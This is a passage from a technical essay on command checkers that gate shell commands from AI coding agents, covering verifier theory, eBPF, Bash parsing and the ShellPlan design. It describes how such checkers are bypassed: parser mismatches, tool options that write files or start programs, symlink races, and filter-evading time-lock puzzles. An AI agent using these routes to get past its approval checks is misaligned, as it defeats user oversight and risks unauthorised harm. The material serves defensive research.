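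Randomness does not help either. Suppose that, for every command, a reviewing model gave the right verdict more than half the time. Its replies have a maximum length, so a very slow program could go through every possible reply, add up the probabilities for each verdict, and choose the more likely one. That program would be right about every command, which is impossible. So every such reviewer has some command that it gets wrong at least half the time.

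More information or better reasoning can make a reviewer right more often. For example, a model that proved Goldbach's conjecture could clear the program that searches for an exception. But the improved reviewer is still an algorithm, so it will fail to judge some commands correctly.

Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit, based on speed, for filters that inspect prompts before a more powerful language model receives them. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but, by assumption, take a certain amount of computing to solve. A model may have time to solve a puzzle and follow the harmful instruction inside it, while a much faster filter cannot tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt. They show that for some models, every such filter fails, though they concede that the models they construct may be contrived.

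They also prove a result about filters that inspect a model's output, which is closer to checking commands. In some settings, no efficient filter can tell harmful output from harmless output, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. But this result assumes that nobody can directly consult the standard that determines what is harmful. A command checker usually has an explicit policy, such as "do not delete f", and its main difficulty is predicting whether the command will violate that policy.

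The results about speed, like those about computability, do not apply to a filter that rejects everything. Such a filter would let no harmful prompt through, so Ball and colleagues require their prompt filters to accept innocent prompts with high probability.

### What remains possible

Chess and White concluded from Cohen's theorem that virus researchers can dismiss, without detailed study, any claim that a method correctly detects "all possible viruses known and unknown". If commands can start arbitrary programs, the same applies to any claim that a command checker stops every harmful command and allows every harmless one.

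A command checker can be sound, meaning that it stops every harmful command, if it is allowed to stop some harmless ones too. The toy checker that stopped everything was sound in this way. A checker can also allow every harmless command if it may miss some harmful ones, as the toy checker that allowed everything did.

Pérez-Acle suggests that a checker should aim for a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, rather than try to classify every program. For a coding agent, the commands it must allow might be `ls` and a few hundred other routine ones, and those it must refuse are the ones that break the policy. The checker may stop any harmless command that it isn't required to allow.

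How useful such a checker is depends on how many everyday commands it can clear, and the theorems set no limit on that number. Cohen warned in 1987 that systems relying on cautious estimates tend to become less and less usable, because they keep refusing access that would have done no harm.

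## How a checker can be sound by refusing what it cannot prove

A checker can be sound without predicting exactly what a command will do. It can compute a larger set of effects that is certain to include the real ones, and allow the command only if the policy permits everything in the larger set. If E(s) is the larger set for command s, the reasoning is:

**Eff(s, σ) ⊆ E(s) ⊆ P**

The designer proves once that the first inclusion holds for every command and every starting state. The checker tests the second inclusion each time it reads a command. When both hold, the real effects respect the policy. When the second fails, the checker refuses the command, although the real effects may be harmless. (In what follows, refusing includes asking the user.)

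The set "any effect at all" always satisfies the first inclusion, but a checker that used it would refuse everything, like the first toy checker. For ordinary commands, a useful checker needs a set small enough to fit inside the policy.

### Tracking a path with three labels

In 1977 Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general method for computing such sets. An analyser steps through a program as if running it, but uses rough descriptions in place of actual values. In *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, Patrick Cousot presents the method as a formal theory of the approximation that undecidability makes necessary.

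Suppose that a program may delete files inside the project and nowhere else. For each variable that holds a path, a checker could record one of three labels. "Inside" stands for every path in the project, "outside" for every other path, and "unknown" for all paths. The checker also needs a rule for how each operation changes a label:

| Label before | After adding a folder name | After moving up to the parent folder |
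|---|---|---|
| inside | inside | unknown |
| outside | unknown | outside |
| unknown | unknown | unknown |

Moving up from "inside" gives "unknown" because the parent of the project's top folder is outside the project, while the parents of its other folders are inside. Adding a name to an "outside" path also gives "unknown", since the result might be the project itself. The top left entry is correct only if the project contains no links to places outside it, so the guarantee depends on that condition.

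Each rule has to satisfy a condition. Write γ(a) for the set of paths that label a stands for, f for the real operation and g for the rule. The rule is sound if, for every label a:

**f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a))**

The new label must cover every path that the operation could produce. A rule that kept the label "inside" after moving up a folder would break this condition, because moving up from the project's top folder leaves the project. The checker could then allow a deletion outside it. If the first label is right and every rule meets the condition, every later label also covers the real path.

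Here is a small program in which n is a number that the checker doesn't know:

| Line | Label of p afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1. Set p to `build/cache` | inside |
| 2. If n = 0, set p to `/srv/shared` | unknown |
| 3. If n = 1, delete p | the checker refuses the program |

After line 2, p is outside the project if n is 0 and inside it otherwise. The only label that covers both cases is "unknown", so the checker has to assume that line 3 might delete anything.

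The program is in fact harmless. Line 3 deletes something only if n is 1, and in that case line 2 has left p at `build/cache`. The checker misses this because it doesn't track how p depends on n. A more precise checker could analyse n = 0 and n = 1 separately, but the number of cases can double with every further condition.

Labels also let the checker reach an answer about a loop, even if the program runs forever. For example, a program might start with p inside the project and then repeatedly move p up to its parent folder. After one round, the checker changes p's label from "inside" to "unknown". After a second round the label is still "unknown", so further rounds can't change it and the checker stops.

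According to *Abstract Interpretation*, a web page on the method, tools that are sound and always finish are much harder to design than tools that lack these properties. The page adds that some industrial analysers raise few or no false alarms, but only for specific families of programs and properties.

### A harmless program that every sound checker refuses

Better labels reduce the number of harmless programs that a checker refuses, but can't reduce it to zero if the language is powerful enough. Let C be any sound checker that reads a program's text and always gives an answer. Suppose the policy forbids deleting a file f, and consider this program, D:

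1. Run C on the text of D.
2. If the answer is "allow", delete f. Otherwise, stop.

D can obtain its own text by reading the file that contains it. If C allowed D, D would delete f, and C would not be sound. So C refuses D. D then stops without deleting anything, which means that C has refused a harmless program.

Anyone who knows that C is sound can therefore conclude that D is harmless. C still can't allow D, because D would then delete the file. A person or a different checker could safely allow D.

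Adding lines that do nothing to D produces an unlimited number of other such programs. The designer can safely add a rule that allows D and all its padded versions, because they consult the old checker, but the new checker still has to refuse D₁, a program that consults it. Automating these repairs doesn't help, because a checker that recognises every program in the series D, D₁, D₂ and so on is still a single checker, and a programmer can write a program that consults it.

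The path example with n and p better shows the practical drawback of a sound checker, since programmers write code like that for ordinary reasons.

### Accepting only a simple language

The argument about D requires a language in which a program can run the checker, so it may not apply to a simpler language. Suppose a program can only be a list of instructions of the form "delete this path", with every path written out in full. A checker can compare each path with the policy and always be right about what the program tries to delete, so it is sound and complete for this language.

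A designer can use such a checker with a richer language by refusing every program that uses anything outside the simple part, as Li's ShellPlan does with Bash. The checker is then sound for the whole language but complete only for the simple part.

The programming language Java applied both ideas to downloaded programs. Web browsers used to download small Java programs, called applets, and run them without the user's approval, which raised much the same problem as an agent's shell commands. Java's compiler translates programs into bytecode, a language of about 200 instructions, most of which work only on values of a particular type. Integer addition, for instance, needs two integers.

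Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* explains how a verifier analyses bytecode before it runs. The verifier steps through the instructions, tracking the type of each value instead of the value itself. Where two branches meet, it records the most specific type that covers both. If one branch leaves an object of class D and the other an object of class E, and both are kinds of C, the verifier records C. If one branch leaves an integer in a storage slot and the other leaves an object there, the verifier treats the slot as uninitialised and refuses the program if a later instruction reads it.

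Bytecode that passes verification can't, for example, present an integer as a reference to an object. The guarantee is narrow. Leroy stresses that Java still checks many other things while the program runs, including whether an array access stays within the array and whether the program may use a given resource.

Java's verifiers also refused some valid programs. *Some legal Java programs are not bytecode verifiable* (Stärk, Schmid and Börger, 2001) gives two short examples that most verifiers of the time refused, including those from Sun, Netscape and Microsoft. In one example, a block of code can end in two ways, and a variable i has a value in only one of them. The block is followed by a `finally` section, which Java runs however the block ends. The compiler produced one shared copy of this section, so the verifiers merged the two cases and could no longer tell that i had a value whenever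 the program went on to read it.

Bernard Serpette's verifier accepted both programs because it analysed the shared section separately for each use. Sun's 1.4.2 compiler solved the problem by copying the section into each place that needed it. Rewriting a program in a form the checker can follow may therefore work as well as improving the checker. After a refusal, a coding agent can likewise propose a simpler command with the same purpose.

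A sound method still needs a correct specification and implementation. Coglio (2003) warned in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification* that inadequacies in the official specification could lead to verifiers that break security or refuse legal programs. Klein and Nipkow (2003) presented a working verifier in *Verified Bytecode Verifiers*, with a machine-checked proof of correctness for a large subset of Java's bytecode.

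### Programs that arrive with a proof

A checker might refuse a harmless program only because it can't prove that the program is harmless. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the program's supplier provide the proof. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the recipient publishes a policy, the supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys it, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

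*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a simple procedure that turns a program into a logical statement, called a verification condition, which implies that the program obeys the policy. Wherever the program reads memory, for example, the statement requires that the program be allowed to read that address. For each loop, the supplier adds an invariant, a fact that holds at the start of every iteration. The supplier then proves the statement. The recipient generates the same statement from the program it received and checks that the supplier's proof is valid for it.

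Necula demonstrated this with a hand-optimised machine-code function that adds up the integers in a list. The recipient only had to check the proof, without needing to understand the optimisations.

An attacker who alters the program or the proof can't make the recipient accept a program that violates the policy. Usually the proof no longer matches the program, so the recipient refuses it. If the proof still matches, the altered program also obeys the policy. The recipient therefore doesn't have to trust the supplier, but it does have to trust its own proof checker and policy.

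Undecidability still limits proof-carrying code. The recipient can always finish checking a proof, but the search for one may never end, and the recipient refuses any program for which nobody has found a proof.

### What the Linux eBPF verifier refuses

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can load small programs written in a language called eBPF, which companies use for networking, monitoring and security. These programs run inside the kernel, where a fault could crash the computer or leak secrets, so a verifier analyses each one before the kernel loads it. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, call this verifier arguably the most widely used abstract interpreter in the world, running on billions of devices.

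The verifier also restricts the language. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a program must always finish, and it may not read arbitrary or uninitialised memory. Before kernel version 5.3, the verifier rejected every program that contained a loop, so programmers had their compilers write out the loop body repeatedly instead. It now accepts a loop if it can prove that the loop ends, but it analyses every iteration. A loop that runs 20 instructions 100 times therefore uses at least 2,000 of the verifier's limit of one million inspected instructions.

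The verifier tracks the smallest and largest values that each register (a storage slot for one number) could hold, along with any individual bits whose values it has determined. If a register holds a value from 2 to 6 and the program adds 10, the verifier records a range of 12 to 16.

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that this method can't clear. The program writes two records, one after the other, into a buffer of 800 bytes. The first record takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and may be at most 800 − u bytes long, so it ends no later than:

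**u + (800 − u) = 800**

The verifier tracks the start and the length separately, and each can be anything from 0 to 800. Adding the two ranges gives 0 to 1,600, so the verifier concludes that the write might go past the end of the buffer and refuses the program. As with n and p, the approximation no longer records how the two values are related.

It can be hard to tell from such a refusal what needs changing. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) notes that the verifier's error message marks where verification stopped, which can be far from where the program lost the required proof.

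Even a sound checker can do damage by refusing valid programs. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, describe an outage in which a whole cluster of computers lost connectivity because the verifier refused valid programs belonging to the networking tool Cilium after a machine restarted. The verifier had followed branches that could never run and ended up with contradictory value ranges.

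Sun (2025) applied proof-carrying code to this problem in *bpf*, a set of proposed changes to the kernel. When the verifier can't establish that an instruction is safe, the kernel passes the problem to an outside solver, which tries to prove that the program can't reach the instruction and break the rule. If it succeeds, the kernel checks the proof and carries on. The solvers run to more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel needs to trust only a proof checker of about 5,000 lines. With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously refused. For the 800-byte example, the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes.

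*Rex* describes an alternative that relies less on analyzing code before it runs. Developers write kernel extensions in the safe part of the language Rust, and a small supporting program enforces other requirements, such as termination, while the extension runs. Cai and colleagues object that the kernel then has to trust Rust's supporting software.

### Mistakes in checkers that were meant to be sound

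The eBPF verifier has also allowed programs that it should have refused. Shachnai and colleagues built Agni, a tool that reads the kernel's source code and tests whether each of the verifier's rules for tracking values satisfies f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a)). Across 16 kernel versions, they found 27 previously unreported bugs, though unrelated changes had since fixed them.

Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, tested the verifier by running programs it had accepted. They recorded the actual register values and checked whether the verifier's ranges included them. In one month they found 15 previously unknown bugs, two of which could let a user with limited permissions take full control of the computer. One came from a conversion between number formats that dropped a minus sign. *Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier* (2024), using a different testing method, reports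 another six critical bugs.

Some of the bugs Sun and Su found were in the range tracking that other researchers had already formally verified. Sun and Su explain that the specification behind such a proof may be incomplete or may differ from the code the kernel runs.

Mistakes that let unsafe programs through can last for years. *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) reports that a verifier's false negatives are typically silent. Programmers complain when a valid program fails to load, but when an unsafe one loads, usually nothing visible happens until somebody exploits it. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a checker is sound.

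Vishwanathan and colleagues report that Agni has since verified the rules for arithmetic and jumps in kernels up to version 7.1-rc1, from 2026. But these rules are only one part of the verifier. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) described a proof for the whole verifier as an open research problem, because the verifier has so many features and changes so much with every kernel release.

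A small proof checker is easier to get right than a large verifier, but it can still be unsound. When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise the 5,000-line checker from Sun's proposal, they found 13 bugs. Some of its logical rules were wrong, and it accepted some proof steps without checking them. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof that made the kernel accept an unsafe program.

The replacement checker, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof. For every question and every purported proof, however malformed, Keel accepts only if the correct answer to the question is "no, the program can't break this rule". It also finishes in time proportional to the size of the input. The proof assumes, among other things, that the C compiler is correct and that the eBPF verifier generates the right question, so a bug in the verifier can still let an unsafe program through.

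In tests, Keel accepted every valid proof that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that the old one had refused, and it was 1.3 times as fast. Making Keel sound took the researchers a great deal of work but had no drawbacks for users.

### The case for deliberate unsoundness

Many experts on program analysis think that soundness is the wrong goal for everyday programming languages. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, wrote that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that did not make deliberately unsound choices. (They set aside methods that check a program piece by piece, as Java's verifier does.)

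Livshits and colleagues give the example of JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. A program can assemble that text while it runs, so a sound analyser often has to assume that `eval` might do anything. Most of its labels then become "unknown", and its results are useless. Practical tools therefore tend to assume that `eval` does nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance. Livshits and colleagues introduced the term "soundy" for such tools, and they list security analysis among the uses where unsoundness is tolerable.

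A command checker that faces attackers can't safely make such exceptions, but it can refuse every program that contains `eval` instead of assuming that `eval` does nothing. Its guarantee then depends on a stated list of language features that it can analyse, and on refusing everything else. A bug finder can't refuse programs this way because its users want them analysed as they stand, but a command checker can always ask a person instead.

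Livshits and colleagues call on researchers to state clearly which features their tools ignore. They also warn that "sound except for X" means little if X turns up in almost every real program. Smaragdakis (2016), who co-wrote the manifesto, makes the related point that an analysis that is sound for a restricted version of a language is typically not sound for the full language.

A checker that refuses whatever it can't analyse will prompt the user more often when commands commonly use features it can't analyse, but it won't miss more harm. Such refusals could be kept tolerable for Java bytecode and eBPF because their designers controlled the language and programmers had to adapt. Nobody designed Bash with a checker in mind. If most of the commands an agent writes use features the checker can't analyse, a sound checker will send most of them to the user.

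## Why the text of a shell command does not settle its effects

Bash is hard to check because it works out much of a command's meaning while running it. A command's effects depend on both its text and the state of the computer, which Li divides into three parts: the files in the project, the files outside it, and the environment, a set of named values that each program inherits from the program that started it. A checker that reads only the text has no information about any of these parts.

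### From text to effect

The command `wc -l $DIR/*.txt` counts the lines in some text files. The shell first parses it into a program name, `wc`, and two arguments. The second argument isn't final yet, because `$DIR` stands for the value of a variable and `*` for any characters in a file name.

The shell then replaces these symbols, a step called expansion. If DIR contains `notes`, the program receives the names of the text files in that folder. If DIR is empty, the argument becomes `/*.txt`, and the program counts lines in text files at the top of the filesystem. If DIR contains `old notes`, the shell splits the value at the space, so the program receives `old` as a file name, followed by the names of the text files in `notes`.

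Expansion can also run programs. In `wc -l $(cat list.txt)`, the shell first runs `cat list.txt` and puts its output into the line, so `wc` counts the lines in whatever files `list.txt` names. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) presents Smoosh, a working shell that is also a precise mathematical model of how shells behave. (POSIX is the standard that Bash and similar shells largely follow.) In this model, running a command requires expanding its words, and expanding a word may require running another command. Predicting a command's arguments can therefore be as hard as predicting the output of an arbitrary program.

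The shell then has to find the program. The name `wc` could refer to a command built into the shell, a function defined earlier in the session, or a program file. For a program file, the shell searches a list of folders stored in the environment and normally takes the first match. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) reports that the checker it examines can't resolve a program name given without a path, because the platform resolves it. The checker also can't carry a variable's value from one statement to the next.

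Each program receives its arguments as a list of strings and interprets them in its own way. For example, `-l` makes `wc` count lines but makes `ls` show details. Some programs run their arguments as another command. Claude Code's *Configure permissions* warns that a rule allowing such a program with any arguments also allows whatever command follows the program's name.

Programs also read environment variables and configuration files that don't appear in the command line, and they can start other programs that do the same. Claude Code's rules against reading a particular file cover its own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file directly.

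### `make test` with two Makefiles

Suppose that two projects differ only in what their Makefiles list under "test":

| Step | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | program `make`, argument `test` | the same |
| Expansion | nothing to expand | the same |
| Lookup | the installed make program | the same |
| Arguments | make looks for a task called "test" | the same |
| Reading the Makefile | the task is `python3 -m unittest` | the task is `rm -r data` |
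| Starting other programs | make starts Python | make starts rm |
| Effect | the project's tests run | the folder `data` disappears |

The two runs are identical until make opens the Makefile. A checker that reads only the command must give both projects the same answer, so if the policy permits running these tests but forbids deleting `data`, it is wrong about one of them. This limit is separate from the halting problem. Even a checker with unlimited computing power would fail, because the command's text doesn't include the contents of the Makefile.

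A checker could also read the Makefile, which would be enough to catch the deletion in project B. In project A, the Makefile runs Python on the project's tests, which are programs too, so the checker would have to analyse them and everything they start. The Makefile can also be hard to interpret. *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016), an article from the new-shell project Oils, notes that make mixes parsing with execution.

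Other files matter too. If the project contains a file called `test`, make may conclude that the task is already done and run nothing.

### Why even parsing is hard

A tool can parse a program in most languages before any of it runs. A shell reads a command, runs it and then reads the next, so earlier commands can affect how it parses later ones. Oils gives this line of Bash as an example:

`array[X=b+2*3]=c`

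The effect of the Bash command `array[X=b+2*3]=c` depends on what kind of array `array` is. If it is a numbered list and b is 1, Bash calculates 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, stores 7 in the variable X, and puts the letter c at position 7. If it is a table with text labels, Bash stores c under the label `X=b+2*3` and leaves X unchanged. An earlier command determines the kind of array, and that command can depend on the result of any program. A parser that always read this line correctly would therefore have to predict the results of arbitrary programs.

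Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, give a similar example with an alias, an abbreviation that the shell replaces before it parses a command. Their script runs a program and defines the alias differently depending on whether the program succeeds. A later line is a valid loop under one definition and a syntax error under the other.

*Morbig* describes a parser of the same name, developed for the installation scripts of Debian, a version of Linux. According to the paper, the grammar in the shell standard is ambiguous, and even dividing the text into words can depend on what has already run. The parser therefore covers only a defined subset of the language. For example, it accepts aliases only at the top level of a script.

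Such difficult cases seem to be rare in ordinary scripts. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017), in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, report that their parser, Morbig, parsed 99.9% of the scripts in their collection. A conservative checker could refuse the rest without much inconvenience. But a successful parse may still differ from the shell's own, and Régis-Gianas and Treinen said in their 2018 slides that they did not yet trust Morbig.

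The right parse also depends on which shell runs the command. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places where the standard leaves a shell's behaviour unspecified and 17 where the behaviour is undefined. While developing Smoosh, they found bugs in Bash, three other shells, the standard and its test suite. A checker therefore has to match the behaviour of the shell the agent uses, including its bugs.

### Predicting effects with static analysis

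Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can still find many harmful mistakes in shell scripts. One such mistake, in the updater for Valve's games service Steam, deleted users' files in 2015. The updater stored the location of its own folder in a variable and later deleted everything in that folder. If the first step failed, the variable was empty, and the deletion started at the top of the filesystem.

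*From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows two attempted fixes that differ by a single character. One deletes files only if the folder is not the top of the filesystem, and the other only if it is. A pattern matcher could easily miss the difference.

Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, present SaSh, a tool that can distinguish such cases. It steps through a script using symbols for unknown values and follows both outcomes of conditions. To work out what a command does to files, it uses specifications that experts wrote by hand. Tested on 61 scripts with 116 documented bugs, SaSh found 115 and gave no false alarms on the corrected versions.

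ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text, gave a relevant warning for 42 of the bugs. When the researchers reworded those scripts without changing their behavior, ShellCheck missed all 42 bugs and SaSh still found them all.

SaSh missed only one bug, in a script that deleted a folder named by the user. Whether the deletion is a mistake depends on what the user wanted, and SaSh's developers didn't want to flag every script that deletes a folder on request.

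SaSh is a bug finder, and its developers do not claim that it is sound. It treats programs without specifications as having no effects, and commands as succeeding unless the script explicitly handles failure. It also usually follows only three iterations of a loop. The developers made these choices because almost any script is dangerous in some conceivable environment, so a tool that warned about every possible danger would flag nearly every script.

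A conservative checker can't make such assumptions, but it doesn't have to consider every conceivable environment if it can inspect the computer where the command will run. For `wc -l $DIR/*.txt`, it can look up the value of DIR and list the matching files.

A conservative check still needs a specification of what each program does. *Caruca* (2025) describes a way to derive specifications by running programs and recording their system calls and changes to files. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues propose having language models draft specifications from manuals, then testing the drafts in a similar way. Such tests can show what a program did in particular runs, but they don't rule out other effects.

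### How the checker and the shell can disagree

Li tested the command checkers of eight production coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. All eight agents parse a command to decide whether to allow it and then pass the original text to a shell, which parses it again. (Li's ShellPlan avoids the second parse by starting the approved programs directly.)

Li gave each test command to an agent's unmodified checker and to Bash in an isolated container. Monitoring software recorded which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose effects broke a read-only policy.

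Some violations occurred because the checker and Bash parsed the command differently. The checkers allowed between 1.5% and 55.8% of 405 harmful test commands that combined various features of shell syntax. Two of the agents share a parsing library with a defect that could make their checkers parse two commands as one. The agents' deny rules then had no effect on the command the checker missed, but Bash still ran it.

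Other violations occurred even though the checker parsed the command correctly, because it didn't account for what the program's own options could do. Li tested this with 55 harmful uses of everyday inspection tools, the kind that people use to search, sort or display text. Every checker allowed some of them. One allowed 9, another allowed 20, and the remaining six allowed between 39 and 47. Li traced these effects to three features of the tools:

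- options that write output to a file
- options or embedded instructions that start another program
- environment variables, set within the command, that change how the tool behaves

Better parsing alone doesn't solve this problem. One checker allowed only 3% of the syntax tests but 71% of the tests with inspection tools. An early version of ShellPlan, which had no rules for individual tools' options, allowed 32 of the 55 inspection-tool tests.

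Li identified 17 causes of violations. Seven were differences in parsing, and five were gaps in handling options, environment variables or output sent to files. Another was that, in one agent, a user's allow rule could override the checker's decision to ask for approval. Two involved the sandbox or the classification of dangerous commands, and the last two were permissive default settings.

Li designed most of these tests to expose flaws, so the percentages don't show how often the checkers fail in everyday use. A separate test used 316 ordinary commands that were not read-only. The seven checkers that could apply a comparable read-only policy wrongly allowed between 2 and 53 of them. The two checkers that allowed only 2 each also stopped 17% and 23% of a set of harmless read-only commands. The four that stopped fewer than 4% of the harmless commands wrongly allowed between 12 and 53 of the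 316.

Li also ran each complete agent with two language models. All 16 combinations produced forbidden effects, 14 of them despite configured restrictions. In most of these trials, Li told the model directly what to run, so the results show that the flaws can be exploited in practice but don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. Claude Code was not among the eight agents. Li excluded closed-source tools whose terms forbid automated benchmarking.

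Public security advisories provide further evidence. Li counted 171 advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass command approval. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents, and 113 concerned OpenClaw, another open-source agent.

Checkers that rely on lists of forbidden commands can also fail because many different commands can have the same effect. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real lists left other ways to do what they were supposed to prevent.

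### Changes between the check and the use

A checker can learn more about a command by waiting until it is about to run. *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, by Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, describes a tool that speeds up scripts by running parts of them at the same time. The tool analyses each script while it runs, because variables and command substitutions often make the analysis depend on the current state of the shell and the files. A command checker could similarly wait for the shell to expand each command and then inspect the actual program name and arguments.

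Even then, files can change after the checker reads them and before the program uses them. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. Suppose a checker reads the Makefile, finds only harmless commands and allows `make test`. If another agent or the user's editor saves a new version before make reads the file, make follows the new version. The gap may last only milliseconds when the check is automatic, but it can last for hours when a person has to approve the command.

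A command can also change the files that determine its effects. `git pull && make test` downloads the latest version of a project and then runs its tests. If the checker approves the whole line in advance, it can read only the old Makefile, but `make` will use the one that git downloads. The two can differ even if no one is attacking the project.

A file path also doesn't settle which file a command will affect, because the path may lead through a symbolic link, an entry in the filesystem that points to another location. Claude Code checks both the link and its target, and its allow rules for files apply only if both match. But the check covers only where the link pointed at that moment, and the link can change afterward.

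One remedy is to check again when opening the file. Li added this to ShellPlan after an audit showed that a folder in an approved path could be replaced with a link before the write. To test the fix, Li ran 1,000 rounds in which another program kept switching between a real folder and a link to a place outside the project. Nothing was written outside the project, but only 83 rounds wrote a file at all, and 741 ended in errors that ShellPlan didn't handle, so the test is weaker evidence than 1,000 completed writes would be.

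The second check protects only the files that ShellPlan itself opens, such as a file that receives a command's output, and not files that a program opens after it starts, such as the Makefile that make reads.

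## Command checkers that come with a proof, and what the proof assumes

Li designed ShellPlan to translate each command once, check the translation, and run that same translation instead of passing the text to a shell, so that no second parser can interpret the command differently. Li's two theorems about ShellPlan are the best argument so far that a checker can provide some guarantee by separating the commands it can clear from those a person has to judge.

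### How ShellPlan handles a command

The translation, which Li calls a plan, consists of simple commands joined by `;`, `&&`, `||` or `|`. Each simple command must name its program literally, but its arguments may contain variables, wildcards and smaller plans whose output becomes part of the argument. ShellPlan passes everything else to a person, including loops and `cd`, which changes the working directory.

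Under a read-only policy, ShellPlan handles `wc -l $DIR/*.txt` like this:

1. It translates the line into a plan with one command, whose program is `wc`.
2. It checks that the policy permits `wc` and that its specification for `wc` permits the option `-l`.
3. It looks up DIR and finds the matching files, which is normally the shell's job.
4. It checks the finished arguments again, because expansion may have produced something that the specification doesn't permit.
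5. It finds the program file for `wc` and confirms that it lies outside the project.
6. It has the operating system start that file with exactly those arguments.

A specification here lists the options and the number of arguments that a program may receive. Anything not listed goes to a person, and a user's allow rule can't override a failed check. Li wrote specifications for 20 core utilities, most of which display, search or sort text. The git specification covers six subcommands that only show information. A project's git settings can make git run other programs, so ShellPlan also won't start git unless every one of those settings is on a list of harmless ones.

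### The two theorems

The first theorem concerns the programs that ShellPlan itself starts. Let N(s) be the set of commands in the approved plan for s, after expansion, and let H be a small fixed set of read-only test commands that ShellPlan uses for its own checks. If ShellPlan doesn't approve the plan, N(s) is empty. For every command s and starting state σ:

**Started(s, σ) ⊆ N(s) ∪ H**

The symbol ∪ combines two sets. The theorem also rules out any part of s ever reaching a shell. Apart from the test commands, ShellPlan starts programs in only one place, after all the checks. Li's proof extends this from simple commands to nested ones.

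This rules out the parsing disagreements that Li found in other checkers, but it doesn't make the approved commands harmless. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) has a similar theorem about a "Command Gate". Whatever a language model outputs, the gate never carries out an action that its decision function denies, provided the function is implemented correctly. A gate that approved the deletion of every file in a project would satisfy both this theorem and Li's first theorem.

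Li's second theorem bounds the effects. It applies only if every program in the plan has a specification:

**Processes(s, σ) ⊆ N(s) ∪ H ∪ T**

**Written(s, σ) ⊆ R(s) ∪ X**

Processes(s, σ) includes programs that other programs start. T contains helper programs that trusted settings outside the project call for. Written(s, σ) is the set of files that the command writes, except any that those helpers write. R(s) contains the permitted files that the plan sends output to. Under a read-only policy, the only permitted destination is `/dev/null`, which discards whatever it receives. The exceptions in X are temporary files that `sort` creates and an index file that git sometimes refreshes.

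The right-hand sides correspond to E(s), the larger set of effects that a sound checker computes, which here is small enough to be useful. Apart from the exceptions, a command that ShellPlan clears under the read-only policy leaves every file unchanged.

Li has published only sketches of the two proofs, so outside researchers can't yet examine the argument line by line. The full proofs and the code are due after a 90-day period in which the makers of the other checkers can fix the flaws in their tools.

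### What fails if an assumption is false

Li first assumes that an attacker controls nothing outside the project. If an attacker has replaced the installed `wc`, ShellPlan approves `wc -l notes.txt` and starts the attacker's program. The first theorem still holds, because ShellPlan starts what it approved, but the second no longer limits the command's effects. An agent could cause the same problem even if no attacker had access to the computer beforehand. If the user approves a command that installs a program outside the project, ShellPlan trusts that program from then on.

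The second assumption is that each specified utility behaves as its specification describes. If an option on the list can write a file, ShellPlan will allow a command that changes files. The specification must also match how the utility parses its arguments. If the specification is wrong about whether an option takes the next word as its value, ShellPlan will check the wrong words.

Li tested this assumption on the installed programs. For all 1,213 options tested, the specifications and the utilities agreed on whether the option takes the next word as its value. An earlier version had nine mismatches. Li also tried all 85 permitted git settings with nine git subcommands, and none of the 765 runs started an unexpected program. These tests cover particular versions of the utilities, and a later version could change what an existing option does.

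A theorem about a design also guarantees little about code that departs from it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. The bugs occurred where the verified parts met the specification, unverified code or supporting tools. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols themselves and found none.

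Li's own audits support both halves of that finding. A line-by-line review of ShellPlan's first version found 15 faults, eight of them relevant to security, and a review of the second version found 18, six of them relevant to security. None of 21 new attack cases succeeded against the third version under the two stricter policies. Under a policy that allows writing inside the project, one succeeded, using a program without a specification.

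The third review did find one other gap under that looser policy. ShellPlan failed to recognise an unusual arrangement of git's data folder and allowed writes to it. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the git folders that ShellPlan recognises, but a user would expect ShellPlan to protect them all. The second review found more faults than the first, so we can't assume that the third found the last one.

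Testing alone would leave more doubt than a proof. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* describes a checker that gave the right answer in all 61 cases of its main test. Its developer then deliberately introduced 50 faults, one at a time, and reran a larger set of tests, which four of the faulty versions still passed.

### Where the second theorem stops

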